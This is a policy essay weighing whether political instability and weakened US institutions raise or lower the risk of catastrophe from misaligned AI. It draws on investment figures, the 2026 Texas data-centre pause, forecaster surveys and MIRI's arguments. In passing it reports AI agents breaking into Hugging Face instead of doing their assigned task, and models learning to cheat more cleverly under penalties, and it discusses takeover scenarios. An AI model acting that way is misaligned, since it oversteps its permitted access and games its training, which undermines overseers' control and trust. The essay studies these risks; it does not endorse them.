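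In 2025 America's democracy rating fell further than in any year on record, but business investment rose by nearly 6 per cent. According to TD Economics' *US Business Investment Outlook 2026* (2026), AI accounted for most of that year's capital spending, while more traditional investment stayed weak, partly because of uncertainty about trade and other policy. In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, Kalyani and Li (2026) found that all the growth in capital spending and research funding among listed American companies came from the largest ones that were positive about AI. Uncertainty seems to have held back other firms much more than AI companies.

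At the start of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest at least $640 billion that year. By October they had raised this to $720 to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Microsoft trimmed its plan by $5 billion because computing capacity was delivered late. According to United Daily News' *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, the company said it had not changed its overall spending plans.

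AI companies have reasons to ignore uncertainty that would deter other firms. A developer that waits a year may lose its place to a rival. The Trump administration also wants AI companies to build, and some companies may welcome political trouble that makes regulation less likely.

Spending might have risen even faster in calmer times. If turmoil cut it by 6 per cent, as estimated from Baker and colleagues' figures, the four companies would otherwise have planned to spend about $775 billion, not about $730 billion, and nobody could detect the difference from the published totals. But with spending growing by 84 per cent a year, a 6 per cent cut would delay it by only about five weeks. Ordinary political uncertainty is therefore unlikely to give safety researchers much extra time.

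Political instability could have a larger effect as the companies borrow more. Andersson, Bobasu and colleagues explain in *The cost of not knowing* that investors demand higher returns in uncertain times, which makes credit more expensive. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that five large technology companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated. It adds that 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one big AI spender to announce a cut within six months, though their doubts seem to be about whether AI will be profitable, not about politics.

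War does much more damage than uncertainty. In October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that Kuwait's economy would shrink by 16.7 per cent in 2026 and Qatar's by 15.6 per cent because of the war with Iran. The war also damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports that the IMF still expected the world economy to grow by 3.1 per cent, because AI investment elsewhere offset the energy shock.

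A war around Taiwan would be harder to offset. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware comes from Taiwan and South Korea. Nobody could replace the factories there quickly, so losing them might delay frontier AI by years. But governments at war would also have a reason to rush their remaining AI into military use.

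### The Texas pause

Politics can also slow data-centre construction directly. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, counted a record number of blocked or delayed projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *US-EU Business Investment Gap Expands Thanks to AI* (2026). The largest test of this came in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott turned against data centres while running for re-election.

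On 3 August Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to join the power grid, and that day the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for those of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for them too. Kearney and Crooks (2026) report in *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* that his reversal put tens of billions of dollars of projects in jeopardy. Developers could not be sure they would get back the deposits they had paid for grid connections.

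Abbott lost the election on 3 November to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa. By 16 November the regulator had resumed issuing permits, before ERCOT had reported its findings. One permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause on grid connections may be continuing, since The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports no public sign by 28 November that it had ended. *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that Hinojosa, who takes office in January, wants to stop approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents.

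The pause has probably delayed AI development very little so far. Companies had asked to connect projects needing 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, and the state's chief utility regulator had said much of that demand would never arrive. In September ERCOT put projects totalling only 66 gigawatts in its top tier.

Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, argues that the projects going ahead have a customer and their own power supply. At the Abilene campus of Stargate, the data centre venture of OpenAI and its partners, Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings by September. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, midway through the pause, though Oracle has not confirmed this.

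Texas is also weak evidence that instability makes AI safer. The policy changed abruptly, but the change came from an elected governor facing voters who wanted limits, and state agencies promptly carried out his orders to halt data center permitting. A government that had lost control of its agencies could not have enforced the halt. The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes the orders, which concerned the grid, household electricity bills and water. They did not require anyone to test an AI model, so nothing ensured that developers would use the delay to make their systems safer.

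### When a delay helps

Extra time lowers the risk only if people use it well. A company that stops training after an incident can put its engineers to work on the fault, but one that is waiting for chips has less computing power for everything, including safety research. A government in crisis may also lose the scientists who test models.

Suppose a dangerous system is T years away, and turmoil delays it by d years but also cuts the amount of safety work people do each year by a fraction c. Before the system arrives, researchers would then complete (T + d)(1 − c) years' worth of work at the original pace, instead of T. That is more work only if c is less than d/(T + d).

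If the system is five years away, a one-year delay helps as long as turmoil cuts safety work by less than about 17 per cent. If turmoil delays the system by five weeks, a 2 per cent cut is enough to cancel the gain.

A year's delay just before a dangerous system arrives is probably worth more than a year's delay now, because researchers can learn more from systems that closely resemble the dangerous kind. Some delays may also be partly temporary. If chips were scarce but engineers kept finding more efficient training methods, developers could advance suddenly once supplies returned.

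To lower the risk, a delay also has to affect every serious developer. Turmoil in the leading country alone would shrink its lead. That would put pressure on its developers to cut safety work and could let a less careful rival finish first. Skilled people who leave may do the same work elsewhere. Physicists who fled Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy, for example, helped the United States build the atomic bomb.

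Since 2025, oversight in the United States has weakened while AI companies have kept building and buying chips. Checks on the president have declined, and CAISI has lost two directors and its freedom to publish assessments. This kind of instability gives researchers almost no extra time and makes dangerous systems harder to catch.

### What a capable state can build

A strong state can develop a dangerous technology faster than a weak one. The US Army tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, less than three years after General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project. The project cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak. It tried several ways of producing the bomb's fuel at once because nobody knew which would work. When copper was scarce, the Treasury lent it more than 13,000 tonnes of silver for electromagnets. By contrast, Libya under Muammar Gaddafi,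 with much weaker institutions, sought nuclear weapons for about three decades without building one.

The project's resources also made the work safer in some ways. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the project had other physicists who could calculate that this was extremely unlikely. Another physicist on the project, Richard Feynman, later recalled visiting the plant at Oak Ridge, where workers who did not know what they were handling had stored uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Feynman insisted that the workers be told of the danger, and the plant's managers changed their methods.

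Secrecy had caused the problem at Oak Ridge. It also left most members of Congress unaware of what they were paying for, and nobody warned families near the first test about fallout. Fear of a German bomb had started the race, but the project continued after American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one. Almost none of the physicist Joseph Rotblat's colleagues joined him when he left.

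The Manhattan Project combined high state capacity with weak outside checks. It supports the worry that a capable government could create something dangerous quickly, but not the idea that weakening the checks on such a government would make anyone safer.

It is also a poor guide to the pace of AI, because private companies now build most AI. The project's budget would be worth more than $30 billion today. The five companies in PYMNTS's count spend about $2.5 billion a day on property and equipment, so they match that budget in about two weeks. A capable government might speed them up by clearing land, building power lines or merging rival teams, but a government too weak to do these things would not stop them.

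### One mistake for everyone

A weak government might also be unable to impose a bad approach to AI safety. Nobody yet knows which methods will keep a highly capable AI under control. If a government took over AI development or made every developer use the same safety method, and it chose a flawed method, every system could have the same fault.

The Soviet Union made this kind of mistake in biology. In 1948 it suppressed genetics in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and Soviet geneticists could not work freely again until the mid-1960s. Biologists elsewhere carried on, so the rest of the world did not lose those years of research.

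Whether variety makes AI safer depends on what happens after one system fails. Suppose five developers each use a safety method with a 10 per cent chance of failing. If they all use the same method, they succeed or fail together, so the chance of any failure is 10 per cent. If they use different methods that fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵), but the chance that all five fail is only 0.001 per cent (0.1⁵).

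Variety is much safer if the developers whose systems still work can contain a system that fails, but much more dangerous if a single escaped system can cause a catastrophe.

Most oversight does not require all companies to use the same method. A rule that companies must monitor their agents during tests, or report break-ins, sets a minimum, and they can still try different approaches beyond it. The danger of a shared mistake is therefore a stronger argument against a government takeover than against regulation.

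Institutional decline does not reliably prevent a takeover either. Losing skilled staff would make a takeover harder, but losing checks on power would make it easier, because fewer people could block or correct a mistaken order. Lysenko's theories lasted so long partly because scientists who disagreed risked their jobs or worse. The Commerce Department could still make a developer obey in June 2026, when it forced two of Anthropic's models offline, even though it had no settled way of checking that its orders were wise.

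### Where each side is right

The effect on risk depends on what has gone wrong. The table gives a rough judgement for five kinds of trouble.

| Kind of trouble | Effect on AI development | Effect on safeguards | Likely effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A president escapes outside checks | Little, or faster if the president favours the industry | Weaker | Higher |
| Agencies lose skilled staff | Little, while private companies do the building | Weaker | Higher |
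| State governments stop and restart construction | Slower, mainly for systems still years away | Little | Slightly lower, unless projects move elsewhere |
| War cuts off chips or power | Much slower | Weaker, with pressure for military use | Either way |
| Turmoil in a country with no frontier developers or major suppliers | Almost none | Local response to an escaped system may suffer | Little change |

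The effect also depends on where the instability occurs. Instability in Taiwan or South Korea could slow nearly every developer, while in a country trailing the United States it would mainly widen the American lead. Declining oversight in the United States is the most worrying case, because most frontier developers work there and other countries have little power to inspect them.

The balance also depends on how close dangerous systems are. If they are ten years away, a halt to data centre construction could delay them, and damaged institutions would have time to recover. If they are months away, companies have probably already installed the computers they need, so a construction halt would come too late. Only something that shut down working data centres, such as a war or a long power failure, could delay the systems much. A shortage of qualified inspectors, however, would matter immediately.

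## How large could the effect be, and does it justify action?

Nobody has measured how much institutional decline changes the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The closest work consists of best guesses about the overall danger from AI, the danger from war, and how certain future events would change forecasters' estimates. These guesses cover different periods and kinds of catastrophe, so nobody can simply add them up.

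### The nearest estimates

In 2020, Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10. When he reviewed that figure in February 2024, he saw a lot of change but no clear direction for the overall risk. He usually rounds such figures to the nearest factor of ten, so even a rise from 10 to 15 per cent would not change the figure he gives.

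Ord gives no figure for institutional decline. His closest estimate is a guess that preventing war between great powers would lower total existential risk by about a tenth. If sounder institutions lowered the risk from AI by the same proportion, his estimate of that risk would fall from 10 per cent to 9. The actual effect could be smaller, because a world war is a far more violent shock than a weakened regulator, or larger, because a regulator deals more directly with AI companies.

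Stephen Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused directly by war in the next century at between 0.05 and 2 per cent. His estimate excludes any increase in AI risk from international hostility. The top of his range is forty times the bottom, even though he had far more historical evidence than anyone estimating AI risk. Great powers have fought about two wars a century for the past 500 years, and he thinks there is about a one in three chance of another before 2050.

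The most alarming recent estimate comes from Paul Christiano, who ran safety work at CAISI until 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In public lectures that year, he said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes for much better odds, but considers the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. He thinks a takeover could come within three years.

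Christiano doesn't estimate the risk with realistic policy, so we can't tell how much he thinks policy would help. But the gap between his two cases is a rough upper limit on how much institutional decline could raise the risk, on his view. If realistic policy would lower the risk from 50 to 35 per cent, for example, losing that policy completely would raise it by 15 percentage points, and a partial decline would raise it by less.

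### What forecasters expect if institutions fail

One study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), came close to asking the question directly. It asked two groups for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and how that probability would change if certain other events happened. The groups were 11 experts who were worried about AI and eight "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two) who were sceptical of the danger. In the main survey, in July 2023, the experts' average probability of extinction was 16.8 per cent and the superforecasters' was 0.25 per cent.

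One of the events was failing institutions. It would count as having happened if, by 2050, any one of these changes had occurred since 2022:

- The richest 1 per cent of Americans gave at least 40 per cent less of their income or wealth to charity.
- The United States or the European Union lost at least 10 points on an international corruption index.
- The share of countries that are autocracies, or of people who live in them, rose by at least 40 per cent.

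The table shows how many times higher or lower the forecasters' estimates of extinction risk would be if each event happened. A figure of 1.0 means no change.

| Event | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions fail by 2050 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| AI arms race with no clear leader by 2030 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 1.3 | 4.2 |
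| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffectual | 23 | Not asked |

Neither group thought that failing institutions would make extinction more likely. This is the most direct evidence against a large effect, but it is weak. Only six of the experts answered that question. None of the three changes concerns an AI regulator or the checks on an American president, and the third could happen entirely outside the countries where frontier developers work. The question was also about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so a lasting loss of control that most people survived would not count.

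Conditional forecasts also don't quite estimate the effect of pressing Ord's imaginary button, which changes one thing and leaves the rest of the world alone. Someone told that corruption has soared by 2050 may infer other things about that world, such as slow AI progress. McCaslin and colleagues suspect a similar inference elsewhere in the survey. The superforecasters lowered their estimates when told that no aligned AI with broadly human abilities existed by 2070, perhaps because they took this to mean that nobody had built AI with those abilities, aligned or not.

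The larger figures in the table need as much caution. The experts' figure of 4.2 combines political neglect with alignment being very hard, and the difficulty of alignment could account for most of it. The figure of 23 depends heavily on one forecaster's answer, and a million deaths would be alarming no matter how governments responded.

A related result suggests that the response to an AI incident does matter, though. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, published a summary online, a reader asked why an incident should raise the estimated risk when it might also shock people into action. The institute replied that worried participants in another of its studies expected to *lower* their estimates after a series of increasingly deadly incidents, mostly for that reason. If those participants are right, much of the harm from institutional decline would come from failures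 to act on warnings, which an index of corruption or charitable giving would barely measure.

### If every step gets worse

Nobody has measured the effect, but we can use invented numbers to illustrate what its size depends on. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds a dangerous system within a given period, a 50 per cent chance that nobody catches it in time, and a 40 per cent chance that people then fail to contain it. Multiplying these gives a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe.

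Suppose institutional decline makes each of the three steps 20 per cent more likely. In a second version, turmoil also delays AI development, cutting the chance that anyone builds the system within the period by 40 per cent.

| | Built | Not caught | Not contained | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decline | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Decline, no delay | 60% | 60% | 48% | 17.3% |
| Decline with delay | 36% | 60% | 48% | 10.4% |

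The risk rises by 73 per cent without the delay (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728), but by only 4 per cent with it (1.728 × 0.6 ≈ 1.037). A slightly longer delay would cancel the increase if it cut the chance of building the system by about 42 per cent or more.

The choice of period affects the result as much as any of the probabilities. A system that arrives a year after the period ends counts as never built, though it may be just as dangerous. If the period is a century, a delay of a few years would hardly reduce the first term, and nearly all the harm would remain unless researchers used the extra time well.

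American politics since 2025 looks much more like the version without a delay, because AI companies have kept building. The 73 per cent figure is still doubtful, because it depends on decline worsening all three steps equally. If decline's only effect were to make it 20 per cent more likely that nobody caught the system, the risk would rise from 10 to 12 per cent.

### Why optimists and pessimists can both think institutions minor

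Raising the probability of each step by a fixed percentage stops making sense when the risk is already high. A step with a 90 per cent chance can't become 20 per cent more likely, because its probability would then be 108 per cent. This problem doesn't arise with odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 50 per cent risk has odds of 1, and a 99 per cent risk has odds of 99.

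If institutional decline multiplied the odds of catastrophe by 1.5, again an invented number, the resulting increase in probability would depend heavily on how dangerous AI was to begin with.

| Risk without decline | Risk with decline | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 0.3 |

People who think alignment is easy, near the top of the table, may agree that bad government raises the risk from AI by half and still not worry, because the absolute increase is very small. For people near the bottom, who think failure is nearly certain, better government saves almost nobody. Institutions matter most to people whose risk estimates fall in the middle.

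Actual estimates span most of this range. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups worked together to find what divided them, and neither moved much towards the other. If institutional decline multiplied the odds by 1.5, it would add about 7 percentage points to the worried experts' estimate and 0.06 to the sceptics'. The two groups could therefore agree about how much institutional decline raises the odds and still disagree about whether it deserves attention.

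A middling estimate doesn't always mean that institutions matter a lot, however. Someone unsure whether alignment is easy or nearly impossible might give equal weight to a 1 per cent risk and a 99 per cent risk, for an overall estimate of 50 per cent. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 in each case would raise that estimate by only 0.4 points, whereas it would raise a simple 50 per cent risk by 10. Christiano's estimate of roughly 50 per cent seems closer to the simple case, because he says the risk depends on what people do.

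### Is alignment mainly a technical problem?

Some people think institutions have little effect on the risk because they see alignment as a technical problem. On this view, the risk depends mainly on whether anybody knows how to make a highly capable AI pursue the intended goals. Even badly supervised companies would use a cheap and reliable method if one existed, because customers want AI that does what they ask, but no regulator could make companies use a method that doesn't exist.

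In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, said its research leaders would put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments responded aggressively. MIRI argues that training changes how an AI behaves without reliably giving it the goals its developers want, and that tests on an AI too weak to take over can't show how it would act once it was strong enough. If so, an inspector could make no mistakes and still approve a lethal system.

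But MIRI does think governments matter. It wants a worldwide halt to work on AI far more capable than people. First it wants an "off switch", meaning that governments would track the necessary computer chips and confine advanced work to a few monitored sites. It thinks American rules copied by a few close allies would not be enough. The off switch and the halt would require far more government capacity and cooperation than ordinary oversight, so institutional decline could prevent the one remedy MIRI believes in. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 can't represent that effect, because the remedy either works almost completely or fails.

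Other researchers who take the danger seriously expect some years to pass between AI about as capable as people and AI far more capable. During those years, they could study systems close to the dangerous kind and use them to help with safety research. Institutions would then have more to do, because someone would have to make companies spend that time on safety and report what went wrong. MIRI's supporters reply that a method can work on every system too weak to take over and still fail on the first one strong enough to do so.

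The technical and political problems also partly overlap. If a safety method is slow, expensive or only partly reliable, laws and competition affect whether companies use it. Christiano, who leads an organisation that works on the theory of alignment, thinks none of the current fixes is dependable. For example, when trainers penalise an AI for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Yet he spent one of his three lectures on remedies such as transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, and he thinks developers should probably slow down now, until the security and governance needed to stop later are in place.

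### Do these probabilities mean anything?

A sceptic could reject all these numbers as opinions. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many past fires, but there are no such records for AI takeovers. Christiano himself says there is no quantitative model or comparable set of past cases to use.

The surveys support this. Between July 2023 and early 2024, the average estimate among McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters rose from 0.25 to 0.94 per cent, mainly because two people raised theirs. Some forecasters also struggled to make their conditional forecasts consistent with their overall estimates. And a good record at predicting events a year or two ahead may be weak evidence of accuracy in predictions for 2100.

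An essay in Breakthrough Journal, written after the Hugging Face break-in, objects more broadly that precise-looking claims about catastrophe often rest on doubtful assumptions about how it would happen. Its two writers have spent much of their careers challenging environmental predictions of doom. They cite a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly make enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. They ask why an AI able to take over enough factories to make the gas could not also make more warheads.

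The essay also calls misalignment "incoherent", because people apply the word both to an AI that follows a harmful instruction and to one that breaks into a website instead of solving the problem it was given. Some people do use the word that loosely, but misalignment in the sense of unintended goals is clear enough, and it covers only the second case. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, and we can see that without settling what humanity as a whole wants.

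Defenders of numerical estimates usually reply that people have to decide what to do anyway. A government that spends nothing on AI safety is acting as though the risk were very small, whether or not it says so. Stating a probability lets others see the assumption and challenge it. "Serious risk" can mean 1 per cent to one official and 40 per cent to another, and they may not notice that they disagree.

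This is a good reason to state a guess, but it doesn't make the guess more accurate. Any estimate of the effect of institutional decline also depends on two guesses, one about how dangerous AI is and one about how much decline changes that danger. If the risk is 20 per cent, the 0.9 in the experts' answers would mean failing institutions lowered it by 2 points, while the invented 1.5 would mean they raised it by about 7. We can't tell from the available estimates which is closer to the truth.

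We can make some decisions without a precise probability, though, by asking how large the effect would have to be to make an action worthwhile and whether it could plausibly be that large.

### Is it worth acting?

Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million a year to the $100 million that Obernolte has in mind would cost an extra $900 million over ten years. American agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million per death, the extra money would have to prevent 90 deaths on average to be worth spending. It would meet that standard if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all of the roughly 340 million Americans by about 1 in 4 million.

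Someone who thinks the danger from AI is very small could still accept that. But the same arithmetic could justify almost any project that someone claims will help prevent extinction, so there also has to be some evidence that the project would work and would not backfire. A testing agency could raise the risk if its approval made people less careful about a system it had failed to understand. CAISI has the advantage that it is clear how testing could help, since British testers have already found vulnerabilities in frontier models, which the developers then disclosed.

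Money and people are limited, so a project also has to do more good than the alternatives. 80,000 Hours compares problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how easily people can make progress on them. By these standards, general work on democracy looks much weaker than work on AI oversight.

Democracy is important, but it already gets a lot of money and attention. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent well over $10 billion on the American federal elections of 2024, more than a thousand times CAISI's yearly budget. Most of that money was spent on winning elections rather than strengthening institutions, but courts, newspapers, universities and campaign groups also work to strengthen them. People have tried to make democracies more stable for centuries, which suggests that few easy improvements remain. Countries have also reversed most of the recent episodes of democratic decline,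 so some recovery would probably happen without extra help.

80,000 Hours reaches a similar view of great-power war. Thousands of people already work on preventing it, and someone worried about AI might do more good working on AI directly. It makes an exception for people who understand both international conflict and AI, because they are scarce. The same is probably true of people who understand both government agencies and frontier models.

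However, work on AI oversight may achieve little without broader institutional repairs. A larger budget would not have protected CAISI's director or its freedom to publish. If the president can silence any agency he dislikes, AI safety depends partly on courts and a Congress willing to investigate, even if many other people are already working to strengthen them.

The choice should depend partly on how soon dangerous systems arrive. If Christiano is right about the next three years, a campaign to change how Americans elect Congress would almost certainly finish too late, while a regulator could hire engineers or begin collecting incident reports within months. If the danger is twenty years away, slower reforms could protect every later attempt at oversight.

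### The danger of taking sides

Work on democracy in the United States now tends to mean opposing Trump, or at least looks that way to his supporters. AI safety isn't yet a partisan issue, and most Republican voters support AI safety rules. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January, so an AI bill would still need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 needed to end a filibuster. If campaigners presented AI safety as part of the fight against Trump, they could lose those votes.

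David Sacks and others have already tried to discredit Jacob Coxon's warning by tying him to nonprofits that Republicans distrust. The accusation would have been more damaging if those groups had also campaigned for Democrats.

Staying out of party politics also has drawbacks. Anyone who urges CAISI to publish its findings is asking the Trump administration to reverse a decision, and will look partisan to some people however they phrase the request. A group that avoided every measure the president disliked could end up defending only voluntary measures.

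Congress can make such measures less partisan by writing them to restrain presidents of both parties. It could give CAISI's director a fixed term and require the agency to publish its findings unless doing so would help an attacker. If the rules took effect after the next presidential election, neither party could be sure whose president they would restrain, so they would be easier to pass. But the agency would be unprotected until 2029, which may be too late.

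### Narrow repairs

The best candidates for early action are institutional repairs that would be worth making under a wide range of beliefs about AI. With more technical staff, a regulator could judge what companies tell it. To get that staff, it would have to pay salaries closer to the companies' own or borrow their engineers for a year or two, with rules against conflicts of interest. Incident reporting would help officials notice patterns that no single company can see, but to be useful it would have to cover break-ins during testing and come with a duty to monitor AI agents.

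The case for these repairs doesn't depend on a high estimate of takeover risk. The essay in Breakthrough Journal is sceptical of predictions of a takeover, but it still describes AI as a powerful tool that criminals and governments could misuse, and argues that the necessary remedies will probably be less sweeping than the debate suggests. A regulator's engineers could investigate AI-assisted cyberattacks as well as misaligned agents, so the money spent on employing them would not be wasted if the warnings about takeover proved wrong.

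People who share MIRI's pessimism would think the repairs far from sufficient, and they might think them harmful if politicians treated them as a substitute for a halt. But a government that wanted to stop dangerous AI projects would need engineers who could recognise one and officials who knew where the chips were. A country that had not begun to build this capacity would find a halt much harder to enforce.
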